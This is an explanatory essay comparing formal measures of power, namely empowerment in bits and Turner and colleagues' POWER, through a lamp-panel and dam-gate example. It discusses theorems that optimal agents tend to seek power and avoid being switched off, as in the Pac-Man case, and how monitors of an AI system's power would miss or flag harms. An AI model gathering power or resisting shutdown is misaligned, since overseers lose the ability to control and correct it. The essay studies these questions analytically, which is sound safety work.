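# Bits of control and the stakes of outcomes in formal measures of power

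## What is being measured when power is given a number?

A formal measure of power assigns a number to an agent's position in the world, based on how much the agent could do from there. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure as a general-purpose drive for adaptive systems. They suggested that an animal or a robot with no better guide does well to stay where it has many options. They compared this to mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player, which players should seek when all else is equal. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, later adopted such measures for other purposes.

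Several formal measures of power now exist, and two of them can rank the same pair of positions in opposite orders. Much of the disagreement is about whether the number should reflect how much the agent's options matter or only how many there are.

### Why AI safety researchers want the number

One reason to measure power is the worry that a capable AI system would gather it whatever its task. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have suspected that such fears project human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals (money raises it,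 physical restraint lowers it) and gave it a formula. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be switched off, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The theorem concerns optimal behaviour, and they left its extension to trained systems for later work. They made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

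A theorem about general tendencies cannot establish whether a particular system is currently gaining power. As Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, that requires measurement. They also see a need to track how much power people keep, because people can lose control to AI systems through many small, unremarkable transfers.

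Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a person who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The person's goals have not changed and no one has taken anything by force, but the person has lost some power, and Oberman tries to measure how much.

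In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective under which an AI system steers towards states where people have more power over the long term, with particular concern for those who have least. In a scheme like this, the measure of power guides the system's actions as well as informing observers, so a flaw in the measure becomes a flaw in what the system does.

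### States, actions and value

Turner et al. and Oberman both use the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the model's parts with a robot that collects empty cans in an office.

A state describes the situation at one moment, including everything about the past that still affects the future. For the robot, the state is the battery level, high or low. An action is a choice the agent can make in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The world then moves to a new state, and chance sometimes affects which one. Searching on a low battery may leave it low or run it flat, each with a fixed probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state, such as searching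 when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. An outcome is a state or sequence of states that the agent's actions can lead to, such as being stranded in the corridor or making a round trip to the charger.

A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is for some goal. For chess, it can give 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. An engineer training a chess program uses one reward function throughout, because it defines the task. Turner and colleagues instead start with an environment that has states, actions and probabilities but no reward, and then consider a range of reward functions, each representing a goal the agent might have.

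Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and 0.81 if it arrives two steps from now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever, starting now, adds up to 10. With γ = 0, an agent counts only the immediate reward.

The optimal value of a state is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can secure from there. For a reward function R and a starting state s₀,

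V*(s₀) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. In golf, if each stroke costs 1 and the player never misses a putt, a ball on the green has an optimal value of −1. The agent need not actually have the goal in question. Optimal value measures how well the agent could do if it pursued that goal, and for this reason some safety researchers call it attainable utility. A teetotaller who lives above a wine shop has a high attainable utility for drinking wine.

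### The bit

The other ingredient is a measure of information that comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. Ten relays have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint positions and store ten bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, another relay doubles the number of positions but adds one bit, and two punched cards hold twice as much as one, as people would expect. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol.

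Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He wrote that the semantic side of communication was "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone line has to carry any message somebody might choose to send and its designer cannot know which. Weaver (1949), explaining the theory in *Scientific American*, gave the example of a sender with exactly two messages to choose from, the word "Yes" and the complete text of the King James Bible. The choice amounts to one bit. The bit measures the sender's freedom of choice, and the length or importance of either message has no effect on it.

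Replacing the sender with an agent and the messages with outcomes turns a measure of messages into a measure of power. An agent who can reliably choose among k outcomes that can be told apart has log₂ k bits of choice.

### Counting outcomes and valuing them

Researchers have built two kinds of power measure. The first counts the outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The best known is empowerment, the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to later states. The second assigns values to those outcomes and measures how much value the agent could secure, for one goal or across many. Turner and colleagues, for example, average optimal value over a range of reward functions.

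Klyubin and colleagues say the main advantage of their informational measure is that it does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states, so nobody has to design a new yardstick for every creature and situation. Heitzig and Potham object that a purely informational quantity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key aspect of power. Their own measure starts from the chance of attaining each of many possible goals, but they also report it in bits. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain scores log₂ k. Readers therefore cannot tell from the unit alone what a published figure measures.

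### The lamp panel and the dam gate

Imagine two people in separate rooms, each with a control the other cannot reach. The first has a panel that sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours. The people who see the lamp value the worst colour at 0 and the best at 1. The second has a switch that opens or shuts a gate in a dam above a town. On the same scale, the people affected value an open gate, which floods the town, at 0 and a shut gate, which keeps it dry, at 100. Both controls work without error and take effect in one step, so noise and discounting do not affect the comparison.

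| | Lamp panel | Dam gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes to choose from | 1,024 | 2 |
| Reliable choice, in bits | 10 | 1 |
| Value of the worst outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the best outcome | 1 | 100 |
| Stakes (best minus worst) | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, the stakes of a position are the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes the agent can bring about, under a stated utility (a scale that gives each outcome a number).

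If power is measured by counting outcomes, the person at the panel has far more of it than the person at the gate. Ten independent two-way switches provide ten bits, so by this measure one lamp panel equals ten dam gates above ten separate towns. The count does measure something real, even though that comparison sounds absurd. The person at the panel can make the world differ in far more ways, and an accomplice watching the lamp could read two teletype characters from a single setting, while the gate could convey only a yes or no. Counting outcomes also avoids the need to agree on what a colour or a town is worth.

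If power is measured by the stakes, the person at the dam has more of it. If values simply add up, it would take a hundred lamp panels to match one gate. Most people who had to decide which of the two rooms to lock before an untrusted AI system arrived would lock the dam room without waiting for a calculation. But somebody had to put lamp colours and a flooded town on one scale, and the figure of 100 is only as good as that person's judgement.

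Oberman requires any acceptable measure of power to track a person's ability to make outcomes different, not their luck in having valuable outcomes within reach. In a third room, the gate is locked shut and there is no switch. The town below stays dry, which is worth 100, but the person in the room can do nothing about it. The room scores zero bits, and its stakes are also zero because its best and worst outcomes are the same. Both measures meet Oberman's condition, so it cannot decide between them.

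Oberman's dominance order also helps explain why the two rooms are hard to rank. Under this order, which he applies before assigning any numbers, one position ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every possible utility. A room with both controls dominates either of the original rooms, since its occupant can do everything that the others can, and no sensible measure should score it lower. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way. Oberman's example is a person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile, since each has an advantage that the other lacks. The same is true of the lamp panel and the dam gate. Someone who cares only about the colour of the lamp does better at the panel, and someone who wants the gate open can get that only at the dam. Measures that respect the dominance order can disagree only on such pairs, so neither answer about the two rooms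 comes from an arithmetic mistake. Each answer depends on something beyond the dominance order, either a rule that all distinguishable outcomes count alike or a scale of values.

The choice between bits and stakes affects which actions by an AI system a monitor flags. If the monitor measures bits, its reading rises by ten when the system takes over the lamp and by one when it takes over the dam. If it measures stakes, the dam sets off the alarm and the lamp barely registers, provided that the scale's designers included the effects on the town.

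The comparison of these measures depends on whether the importance of outcomes is part of power. If it is, the first alarm mismeasures power, because control over a town's survival is more power than control over a lamp. If it isn't, the alarm measures power correctly but gives the watcher only half of what they need to know. On this view, the person at the dam has a small amount of power over something that matters a great deal, and that importance should be assessed separately, with its own evidence and disputes.

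## What does empowerment count, and what does it leave out?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will perceive, regardless of how important the outcomes are. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines it by treating the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting, and its sensors receive the message some time later. The more of the message gets through, the more control the agent has.

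### The definition

A is the sequence of actions an agent takes over the next n steps, and S is what its sensors register at the end. For each action sequence a, the environment determines the probability p(s | a) of each reading s. These probabilities make up the channel, and empowerment is calculated from them alone.

The uncertainty about the reading is its entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where the sum runs over all readings. It equals log₂ k if k readings are equally likely and 0 if one reading is certain. H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

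I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

or how much the reading reveals, on average, about the actions.

Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. If the person at the lamp panel always picks red, the colour of the lamp reveals nothing about the choice and the mutual information is zero, although the person could pick another colour at any moment. Empowerment therefore takes the largest value that any mixture of actions could give:

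E = the maximum, over all probability distributions p(a), of I(A; S)

Engineers call this quantity the capacity of the channel. It measures what the agent could do, whatever the agent in fact does.

A correlation between actions and sensor readings is not enough for empowerment. If someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains, there is high mutual information between the umbrella and the weather. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, therefore require that p(s | a), the probability of reading s given action a, describe what happens when the action is imposed regardless of circumstances. Opening an umbrella on a dry day brings no rain, so the umbrella gives its owner no empowerment over the weather.

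Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose moving the dam switch to "shut" always works, but moving it to "open" works only half the time. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) analyze a channel of this shape in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. If the person tries both positions equally often, the mutual information is 0.31 bits. The best mixture tries "open" two times in five and yields 0.32 bits, which is the empowerment. A switch with no effect on the gate would score zero, but one wired backwards would score a full bit, because the person can learn to press the opposite side. For larger problems, a standard algorithm adjusts the mixture of actions step by step until the mutual information stops rising.

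### Without noise, the logarithm of a count

If the world is deterministic, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading, so H(S | A) is zero. Mutual information then equals H(S), which is largest when the agent makes every reachable reading equally likely. With k distinct reachable readings, E = log₂ k, so the lamp panel has 10 bits of empowerment and the dam gate has 1.

Empowerment counts the different outcomes an agent can reach and ignores how many sequences of actions lead to each one. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells. Over five steps it has 3,125 possible sequences of actions but can end up in only 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. An agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same has zero empowerment.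 An agent that a predator has eaten also has zero empowerment, because its choice of action no longer makes any difference.

In the usual version of empowerment, which the calculations below use, S is the reading at the end of the sequence. Klyubin and colleagues mention an alternative in which S includes every reading along the way, and the two versions can give very different values. Suppose the person at the dam can move the switch once a minute for ten minutes. At the end the gate is either open or shut, which is 1 bit. The full record of the ten minutes can take 1,024 forms, which is 10 bits. The dam still scores lower than the panel, which has 100 bits when every reading is included.

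### A drive for any creature

Klyubin and colleagues left value out of empowerment so that one measure would fit every creature. A bacterium benefits from seeking sugar, a chimpanzee from seeking status and a person from seeking money. A separate utility function could describe each of them, but in their view sugar, status and money all widen the range of things a creature can do. They suggested that evolution may have given animals a general drive towards situations that offer more options, because selection by death works poorly when populations are small and a single mistake can be fatal.

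Proponents of empowerment accept that it can favor abilities that aren't useful in the ordinary sense. If empowerment guided the evolution of a species that lived in total darkness, and every sense organ used up resources, the species would lose its eyes. But if it could produce a flash that its eyes could detect, it would keep both, whether or not the flash was useful.

Empowerment does not depend on the stakes of outcomes, because its formula contains only the probabilities p(s | a). The gate would still score 1 bit if the value of a dry town rose from 100 to 10,000, or if the town were replaced by an empty field or a city of a million people. The panel would still score 10 bits if one of its 1,024 colours were the signal for a missile launch. Renaming the outcomes does not change the score either, because a one-to-one relabelling leaves the set of probabilities unchanged.

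### How finely to describe the outcomes

Grouping several outcomes under one name changes the empowerment score. If the person at the panel can distinguish only eight colours, the panel gives 3 bits. The figure of 1,024 colours also depended on how the outcomes were described. If the panel has smooth dials, and 1,024 is just the number of colours an ordinary eye can separate, then a person with an instrument that resolves 2²⁰ colours has 20 bits with the same lamp. If the panel has only 1,024 settings, a better instrument adds nothing, because capacity can never exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions. The stakes of the lamp stay at 1 in every case, as long as the extra shades are worth between 0 and 1.

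Any measure of this type therefore needs a rule for when two outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reader who can turn a page with either hand. The two actions have the same outcome if you look only at which page is open, but different outcomes if you also notice how the hands move. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon may observe that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, even indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

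This settles the question, but it makes empowerment depend on what the agent can perceive. Suppose the grid contains a box that the agent can push. An agent that perceives the box's position has up to 7.79 bits over five steps when it stands nearby, or about 220 distinguishable endings. An agent that perceives only its own position has 5.93 bits everywhere, although it can push the box just as far. A monitor that scored an AI system by the system's own sensors would record a gain in power when the system acquired a camera, even if its effects on the world were unchanged, and no gain when the system took control of something it could not observe.

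An agent's sensors also limit its empowerment. In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings and used simulated evolution to choose its movements. When they allowed it long jumps, its empowerment reached 4 bits, the maximum for that sensor, in all six places they tested, so by that measure all six were equally good.

Many real quantities, such as position or brightness, vary continuously, and for these the score can be infinite, because without noise a single real number can carry unlimited information. Real systems always have noise, but a computer model may not, so the researcher has to assume some. In the standard model of a noisy continuous channel, halving the noise adds almost one bit if the signal is strong. The researcher can instead sort readings into bins, but then the score can depend on where the bin edges fall. Salge and colleagues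 describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent can reach two bins in one step, and at 1.0 only one, so it seems to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

### Options for goals not yet known

The argument for counting starts from the fact that we don't know the future. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and had never compared their lives with and without a corkscrew. Salge and colleagues call what the owner gains "preparedness". They treat empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, and say it should lead to behaviour that helps with a wide range of goals.

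In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average distance from all the others. The cells with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance, so an agent that might have to go anywhere should wait in one of them. Salge and colleagues caution that this relation cannot hold in general, because the world may be quite different beyond the steps that the calculation covers. They also point out that the measure is unsuitable for some tasks, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a goal in a state with low empowerment.

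Ji and colleagues proved a version of the claim. In their model, an agent has a set of skills, which are ways of behaving from a given starting state. Each state is assigned a random reward, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected return. The average return is then at least a fixed multiple of the mutual information between the choice of skill and the later state. More bits therefore guarantee a higher minimum average return on tasks that nobody has specified in advance, which is close to what defenders of the measure had long hoped for.

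In its basic form, the guarantee assumes that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, so no state is more likely than another to matter. Applied to the two rooms, this means that a shade of green is as likely to matter as a flood. On that assumption the panel is the better position, because the best of 1,024 draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two only 0.56.

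Even then, more bits don't necessarily mean better prospects. Ji and colleagues make the point with an example close to this one. In one position, the agent can choose between two outcomes with certainty, which is 1 bit. In another, it can aim at any of three outcomes and hits its target 80% of the time, with misses split evenly between the other two, which is 0.66 bits. With rewards drawn as before, the average return is 0.56 standard deviations in the first position and 0.59 in the second, because the benefit of a third option slightly outweighs the loss from imperfect aim.

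When states do not matter equally, the guarantee can fail. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which the rewards vary only in ways the agent's skills cannot affect, so the agent can have any number of bits and gain nothing from them. They also consider outcomes packed into a tiny region of a continuous space where the reward changes gradually. The number of bits can grow without limit while all the skills earn almost the same return. The lamp panel is a small example, since it has 1,024 outcomes but the best is worth only one unit more than the worst. Uncertainty about goals is a good reason to want options, but it favours the panel only if one thinks a lamp colour is as likely to matter as a flood. Rules that measure a person's freedom by counting options have the same problem.

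### Looking further ahead

A second defence is that empowerment will reflect the importance of momentous choices if it is calculated far enough ahead. A flood matters partly because of what it makes impossible afterwards.

The two rooms can illustrate this over two steps. Suppose the person at the dam lives in the town. If they shut the gate, they can choose among 4,096 distinguishable outcomes the next day, with roads, shops and work all as usual. If they open it, the only outcome is waiting on a roof. After two steps they can therefore reach 4,096 + 1 = 4,097 different endings, so the gate scores log₂ 4,097, or just over 12 bits. The person at the panel can still finish with any of 1,024 colours, so the panel stays at 10 bits. The gate now scores higher than the panel, although the calculation puts no value on the town.

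The person's next position has an empowerment of 12 bits if the gate is shut and zero if it is open. An agent that prefers high empowerment will therefore keep the gate shut without being told that floods are bad.

Empowerment is a much weaker measure of how much power the switch confers. If someone else locks the gate shut and removes the switch, the person who controlled it can still choose among the 4,096 outcomes available in a dry town the next day, and scores exactly 12 bits. The ability to drown the town added less than a thousandth of a bit, because the flood is only one more outcome among thousands.

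That also makes the reversal fragile. If the person at the panel lives in the same town, and somebody else keeps the gate shut, that person can set the lamp and then choose among the same 4,096 outcomes. If the lamp keeps its colour, there are 1,024 × 4,096, or 2²², possible outcomes, and the panel again gives more empowerment, 22 bits to 12.

Someone also has to choose how many steps ahead to calculate. A one-step calculation misses the flood. In the maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and mostly reflects whether there are walls next to the agent. At ten steps it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and reflects the layout of the maze. At a hundred steps, as Salge and colleagues point out, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better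 for them than another. Permanent losses are an exception, since an agent on a roof it can never leave scores zero over any number of steps. Longer calculations also take more computation, because five possible actions make almost ten million sequences over ten steps.

So the longer horizon helps most when the harm is irreversible and falls on the agent itself.

### Harm that falls on other people

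Suppose the person at the dam lives on a hill outside the town and does all their business elsewhere. They can reach the same 4,096 outcomes the next day whether the gate is open or shut. If they can see the town from the hill, there are 8,192 possible outcomes in total, and the score is 13 bits. The flood adds one bit, as would a light that could be on or off. If they cannot see the town, the gate adds nothing. In both cases the person's next position scores the same with the gate open or shut, so an agent guided by its own empowerment has no reason to spare the town. Looking further ahead would change this only if the flood eventually removed some of the person's options.

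This follows from the definition. Klyubin and colleagues say that what other agents perceive "does not matter", because empowerment describes the link between one agent's actions and that agent's own sensors. The flood reduces the townspeople's empowerment to almost nothing, but that has to be calculated separately for each of them. Salge and colleagues summarise work on agents that share an environment, in which one agent can sometimes gain empowerment only at another's expense. A monitor that tracked everyone's scores would detect the flood, but it would miss harms that take no options away, such as a constant ache that leaves a person able to do everything they did before.

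### Whether empowering people would be enough

Some people who work on AI alignment go further and argue that a safe AI system could aim to maximise people's empowerment instead of its own, and would need almost no other goal. They reason that more wealth, knowledge, health and influence will help people get whatever they want in the distant future, so plans for very different long-term goals look alike for a long time. A system that empowers people would therefore serve their goals without having to know them. This would remove one of the hardest tasks in alignment, giving a machine an accurate and detailed model of human values. Advocates add that getting specific values wrong, or fixing them in place, could be disastrous, because the values that differ most from a wish for more options are also the most likely to change.

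One objection is that people want to enjoy themselves and avoid suffering for their own sake, not merely as a means to future influence. A system that maximised their options could therefore produce outcomes different from the ones they want.

A related objection is that almost any plan requires a person to give up alternatives. A tourist who goes down in a submarine has very few options until it surfaces, and a protester who is tied to a tree has fewer still. Both chose this, and a system that protected their options at every moment would get in their way.

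Advocates reply that many apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of empowerment for another, as when somebody spends money on an evening with friends and strengthens those friendships. They concede that other choices, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, trade future options for present pleasure. They therefore claim only that empowerment captures the long-term part of what people want, and they expect the short-term part to be much easier to model. Critics respond that somebody must then decide where the long term begins, because a system with too short a horizon would prevent people from committing to anything, while one with too long a horizon would never let them spend their savings.

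Another objection is that empowerment, as defined, doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions will do. Imagine a box that scrambles whatever a person does and uses the result to determine the world's future. Each action leads to a different future, so the person has an enormous number of bits, but they can't tell which action leads to which future and so can't choose a good one. The scrambling is a one-to-one relabelling of outcomes, so it doesn't change empowerment. Advocates can reply that nobody would build such a box, or that a realistic estimate should count only what a person could work out how to do. The second reply adds the person's knowledge to the measure, whereas the original formula requires only that different actions produce different readings.

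People do not always want more power. Some would like others to have a share of it, some worry about what it would do to them, and hardly anyone would want to be able to destroy the sun by mistyping. Empowerment is measured in bits, so it counts destroying the sun as just one more outcome a person can bring about.

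## Do measures based on value register how much is at stake?

Measures based on value assign a number to each outcome, so they could give the destruction of the sun more weight than a change of lamp colour, but whether they do depends on the numbers somebody chooses. The main example is POWER, the measure of Turner and colleagues, which averages how well an agent could do over a range of goals. With one plausible set of goals, POWER ranks the lamp panel above the dam gate, as empowerment does, but with another, the gate scores more than thirty times as high as the panel.

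### From attainable utility to POWER

POWER is built from attainable utility, the optimal value of a state for one goal. The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives an example with money, where attainable utility is how many more dollars a person could get within a year by acting optimally, regardless of how many they already have.

Attainable utility for a single goal is a poor measure of power, because even a prisoner has high attainable utility for the goal of sitting in a cell. Turner and colleagues therefore average attainable utility over many reward functions, using a probability distribution, D, that makes some reward functions more likely than others.

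The plain average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent cannot change, and it usually grows without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1, because rewards from an ever longer future pile up. POWER corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over reward functions R from D, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns their sum into a weighted average reward per step. A POWER of 0.7 means that an agent with a random goal from D, acting optimally, can expect a weighted average reward of 0.7 per step from the next step onwards.

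Suppose each person in the two rooms sets the control once and the outcome then lasts forever. The best outcome contributes its reward times γ/(1 − γ), which the factor at the front of the formula cancels. POWER is therefore the expected reward of the best outcome that person can reach, whatever the discount rate.

The discount rate matters when outcomes do not last. Turner and colleagues work out a case that applies to a dam gate with a strong spring. The person can hold the gate shut forever, but if they open it, it closes again one step later. When the rewards for "open" and "shut" are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER with the gate shut is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or 0.59 at γ = 0.9. An ordinary gate scores 0.67 and a jammed one 0.5. The sprung gate and the ordinary gate both have one bit of empowerment over any number of steps, because the person can always arrange for either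 position at the end. POWER therefore distinguishes these two gates where empowerment does not, but the difference does not depend on what happens to the town.

### Rewards on one scale, and rewards on two

To illustrate POWER, Turner and colleagues draw each state's reward independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This distribution assumes as little as possible about the goal, given that rewards lie in that range. If k rewards are drawn, they divide the interval into k + 1 gaps with the same average length. The largest reward lies one gap below the top, so its average is k/(k + 1).

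The panel therefore has a POWER of 1,024/1,025, or 0.999, and the gate has 2/3, or 0.667. POWER ranks the panel above the gate, as empowerment does, but the panel has ten times as many bits as the gate and only one and a half times the POWER. Doubling the number of colours would add a whole bit of empowerment but less than 0.0005 of POWER.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. An agent reaches this limit if it can get to every state in one step and stay there. Extra options thus bring the agent closer to a limit set by the distribution of rewards.

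This distribution, like the random rewards in the guarantee for empowerment, makes a shade of green as likely to matter as a flood. POWER then reflects the stakes no better than empowerment does, even though it is calculated from values.

Building the stakes into D fixes this. Suppose D draws the reward for each lamp colour uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the reward for each gate position uniformly between −50 and 50. The widths of these ranges, 1 and 100, match the stakes of the two rooms. Some goals in D reward a flood, but a typical goal depends a hundred times more strongly on the gate than on the lamp. The panel now scores 0.499 and the gate 16.7.

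| | Lamp panel | Dam gate |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 10 | 1 |
| POWER, all rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.667 |
| POWER, lamp between −0.5 and 0.5, gate between −50 and 50 | 0.499 | 16.7 |

Adding colours cannot put the panel back ahead of the gate. No colour is ever worth more than 0.5, so the panel's POWER stays below 0.5 however many colours it has. The gate would also come out ahead with less lopsided stakes. If its rewards cover a range of width w centred on zero, its POWER is w/6, which overtakes the panel's when w is just under 3. A dam that matters three times as much as a lamp therefore outweighs 1,022 additional colours.

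Neither room dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the distribution. The ranking also assumes that each person has to stay in one room. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, their POWER differs by at most the width of the reward range times (1 − γ). With rewards between −50 and 50 and γ = 0.99, that is a difference of at most 1, compared with about 16 if the door locks behind the person who enters. The difference in POWER between the rooms should therefore matter much more to a guard deciding which room to lock than to someone who can move freely between them.

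### Luck and control

The rewards in the last row of the table average zero, and POWER depends on that average. Suppose a room has no switch, so the same outcome happens whatever the occupant does, and the reward for that outcome is uniform between 0 and 200. The occupant's POWER is the average reward, 100. If the rewards for the gate run from 0 to 100 instead of −50 to 50, the person at the dam has a POWER of 66.7, which is lower than the occupant's even though the person at the dam decides whether a town floods and the occupant can't change anything.

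Oberman rejects POWER as a measure of human power partly because it mixes control with expected luck. A state in which the agent receives large rewards regardless of its actions gets a high score. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward of the present state but keep the later rewards that the agent will receive whatever it does.

A version of the problem exists even when all rewards are between 0 and 1. In an example from the POWER paper, an inescapable final state has a POWER of 1/2 but an empowerment of zero. This does little harm as long as every state's reward has the same average, because luck then adds 1/2 to every position and the differences between positions come from choice. But POWER can register stakes only if outcomes have different reward distributions, and then their averages may differ too. Anyone who gives the flood a wider range of rewards than the lamp therefore also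 has to make the averages match, or subtract what the agent would get by choosing at random. Subtraction leaves the person at the dam with 66.7 − 50 = 16.7, as before, and the person in the room without a switch with 0.

Luck can also come from what the agent doesn't know. POWER assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy for each goal, and one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues concede that it would be wrong to conclude that a buyer has the power to win. They illustrate this with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions. Half lead left, where the agent can easily reach either of two endings. The other half lead right, where one action leads to a prize ending, another to a second ending, and all the rest to a third. POWER is greater on the right because three endings are within reach, but an agent that has to find the two special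 actions by trial and error would do better on the left.

Their repair replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER at the start is then 0.5 for an agent that acts at random, 0.75 for one that knows how to reach every ending except the two obscure ones, and 0.83 for one that knows how to reach all five. The same repair would work for the box that scrambles a person's actions, since a person who cannot tell which action leads where knows no policy that beats acting at random. But the stakes still have to come from D.

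### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution D over goals. If D contains only the goal of reaching one particular state, that state gets the highest possible POWER, even if it is a dead end. Critics, including Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, see this dependence as the weak point of theorems about power-seeking.

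The theorems do not rely on one favoured distribution, however. They compare states by a method that Turner and colleagues liken to a vote. The method takes a distribution and relabels it in every possible way, so that the rewards that belonged to one state now belong to another. It then counts the relabelled distributions under which state A has more POWER than state B, and those under which A has less. If the first count is at least as large as the second for every starting distribution, then A has at least as much POWER as B for "most" distributions.

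The proof assumes that A's options include a copy of B's. The panel's options include a copy of the gate's, because any two colours can stand in for "open" and "shut". Swapping the rewards of the two gate positions with those of the two colours turns each relabelling that puts the gate ahead into a distinct one that puts the panel ahead. At least as many relabellings therefore put the panel ahead as put the gate ahead.

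The two rooms have 1,026 outcomes between them, 1,024 colours on the panel and two gate positions. If the reward distribution makes two outcomes momentous, with rewards between −50 and 50, and the rest trivial, there are 525,825 ways to choose the momentous pair. In 523,776 of them, or 99.6%, both are on the panel, so two colours matter as much as a flood and the gate's position is trivial. In 2,048 cases there is one in each room, and the panel still scores slightly higher, 12.75 to 12.50, because it has more trivial outcomes to fall back on. Both are at the gate in only one case. The panel therefore scores higher in all but one of the 525,825 cases, and the exception is the case in which the dam really is above a town.

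The theorem still holds. Turner and colleagues note that "most" gives every relabelling equal weight, although some may be more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Equal weight makes sense for their question, which is what to expect of an agent whose goal could be anything. But if we already know which outcome is the flood, equal weighting ignores that knowledge.

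Their Pac-Man example shows the same insensitivity to stakes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays in a single "game over" state forever. In other directions, thousands of different long-run outcomes remain open. So if the agent does not discount the future, not going left is optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, including many that look nothing like the real score. The result supports the concern that AI systems would resist being switched off, but it does not depend on death being important. The same theorem implies that a robot in a room tends not to stay forever on any particular spot.

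The option that wins the vote can also have less POWER under a given distribution. POWER is an average, so it depends on the size of the rewards, whereas a vote records only which side is larger. Suppose one goal in fifty is about the dam and gives 100 to one position of the gate and 0 to the other, while all other goals give 0 to both. If the rewards for the lamp run from 0 to 1 for every goal, the gate has a POWER of 2 and the panel 0.999, even though the panel is better for 49 goals out of 50.

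Turner and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the action more likely to be optimal can lead to a state with less POWER. In one small example, one road leads to a junction from which an agent can reach three endings, and a more direct road leads to a junction with only two of those three. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 3/4 at the first junction and 2/3 at the second. But the direct road is optimal for two goals in three, because going past the first junction is a detour unless the third ending is the best. They describe the probability that an action is optimal as a kind of median and POWER as a mean, and a measure has to use the mean to register rare but enormous consequences.

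### The objections to empowerment

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) says that POWER "seems better" than empowerment. An appendix to the paper on optimal policies gives reasons for this other than that empowerment ignores importance.

One complaint about empowerment concerns the choice of how many steps to look ahead. POWER uses the agent's discount rate, γ, instead. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it never converges as that number grows. POWER always converges as γ approaches 1.

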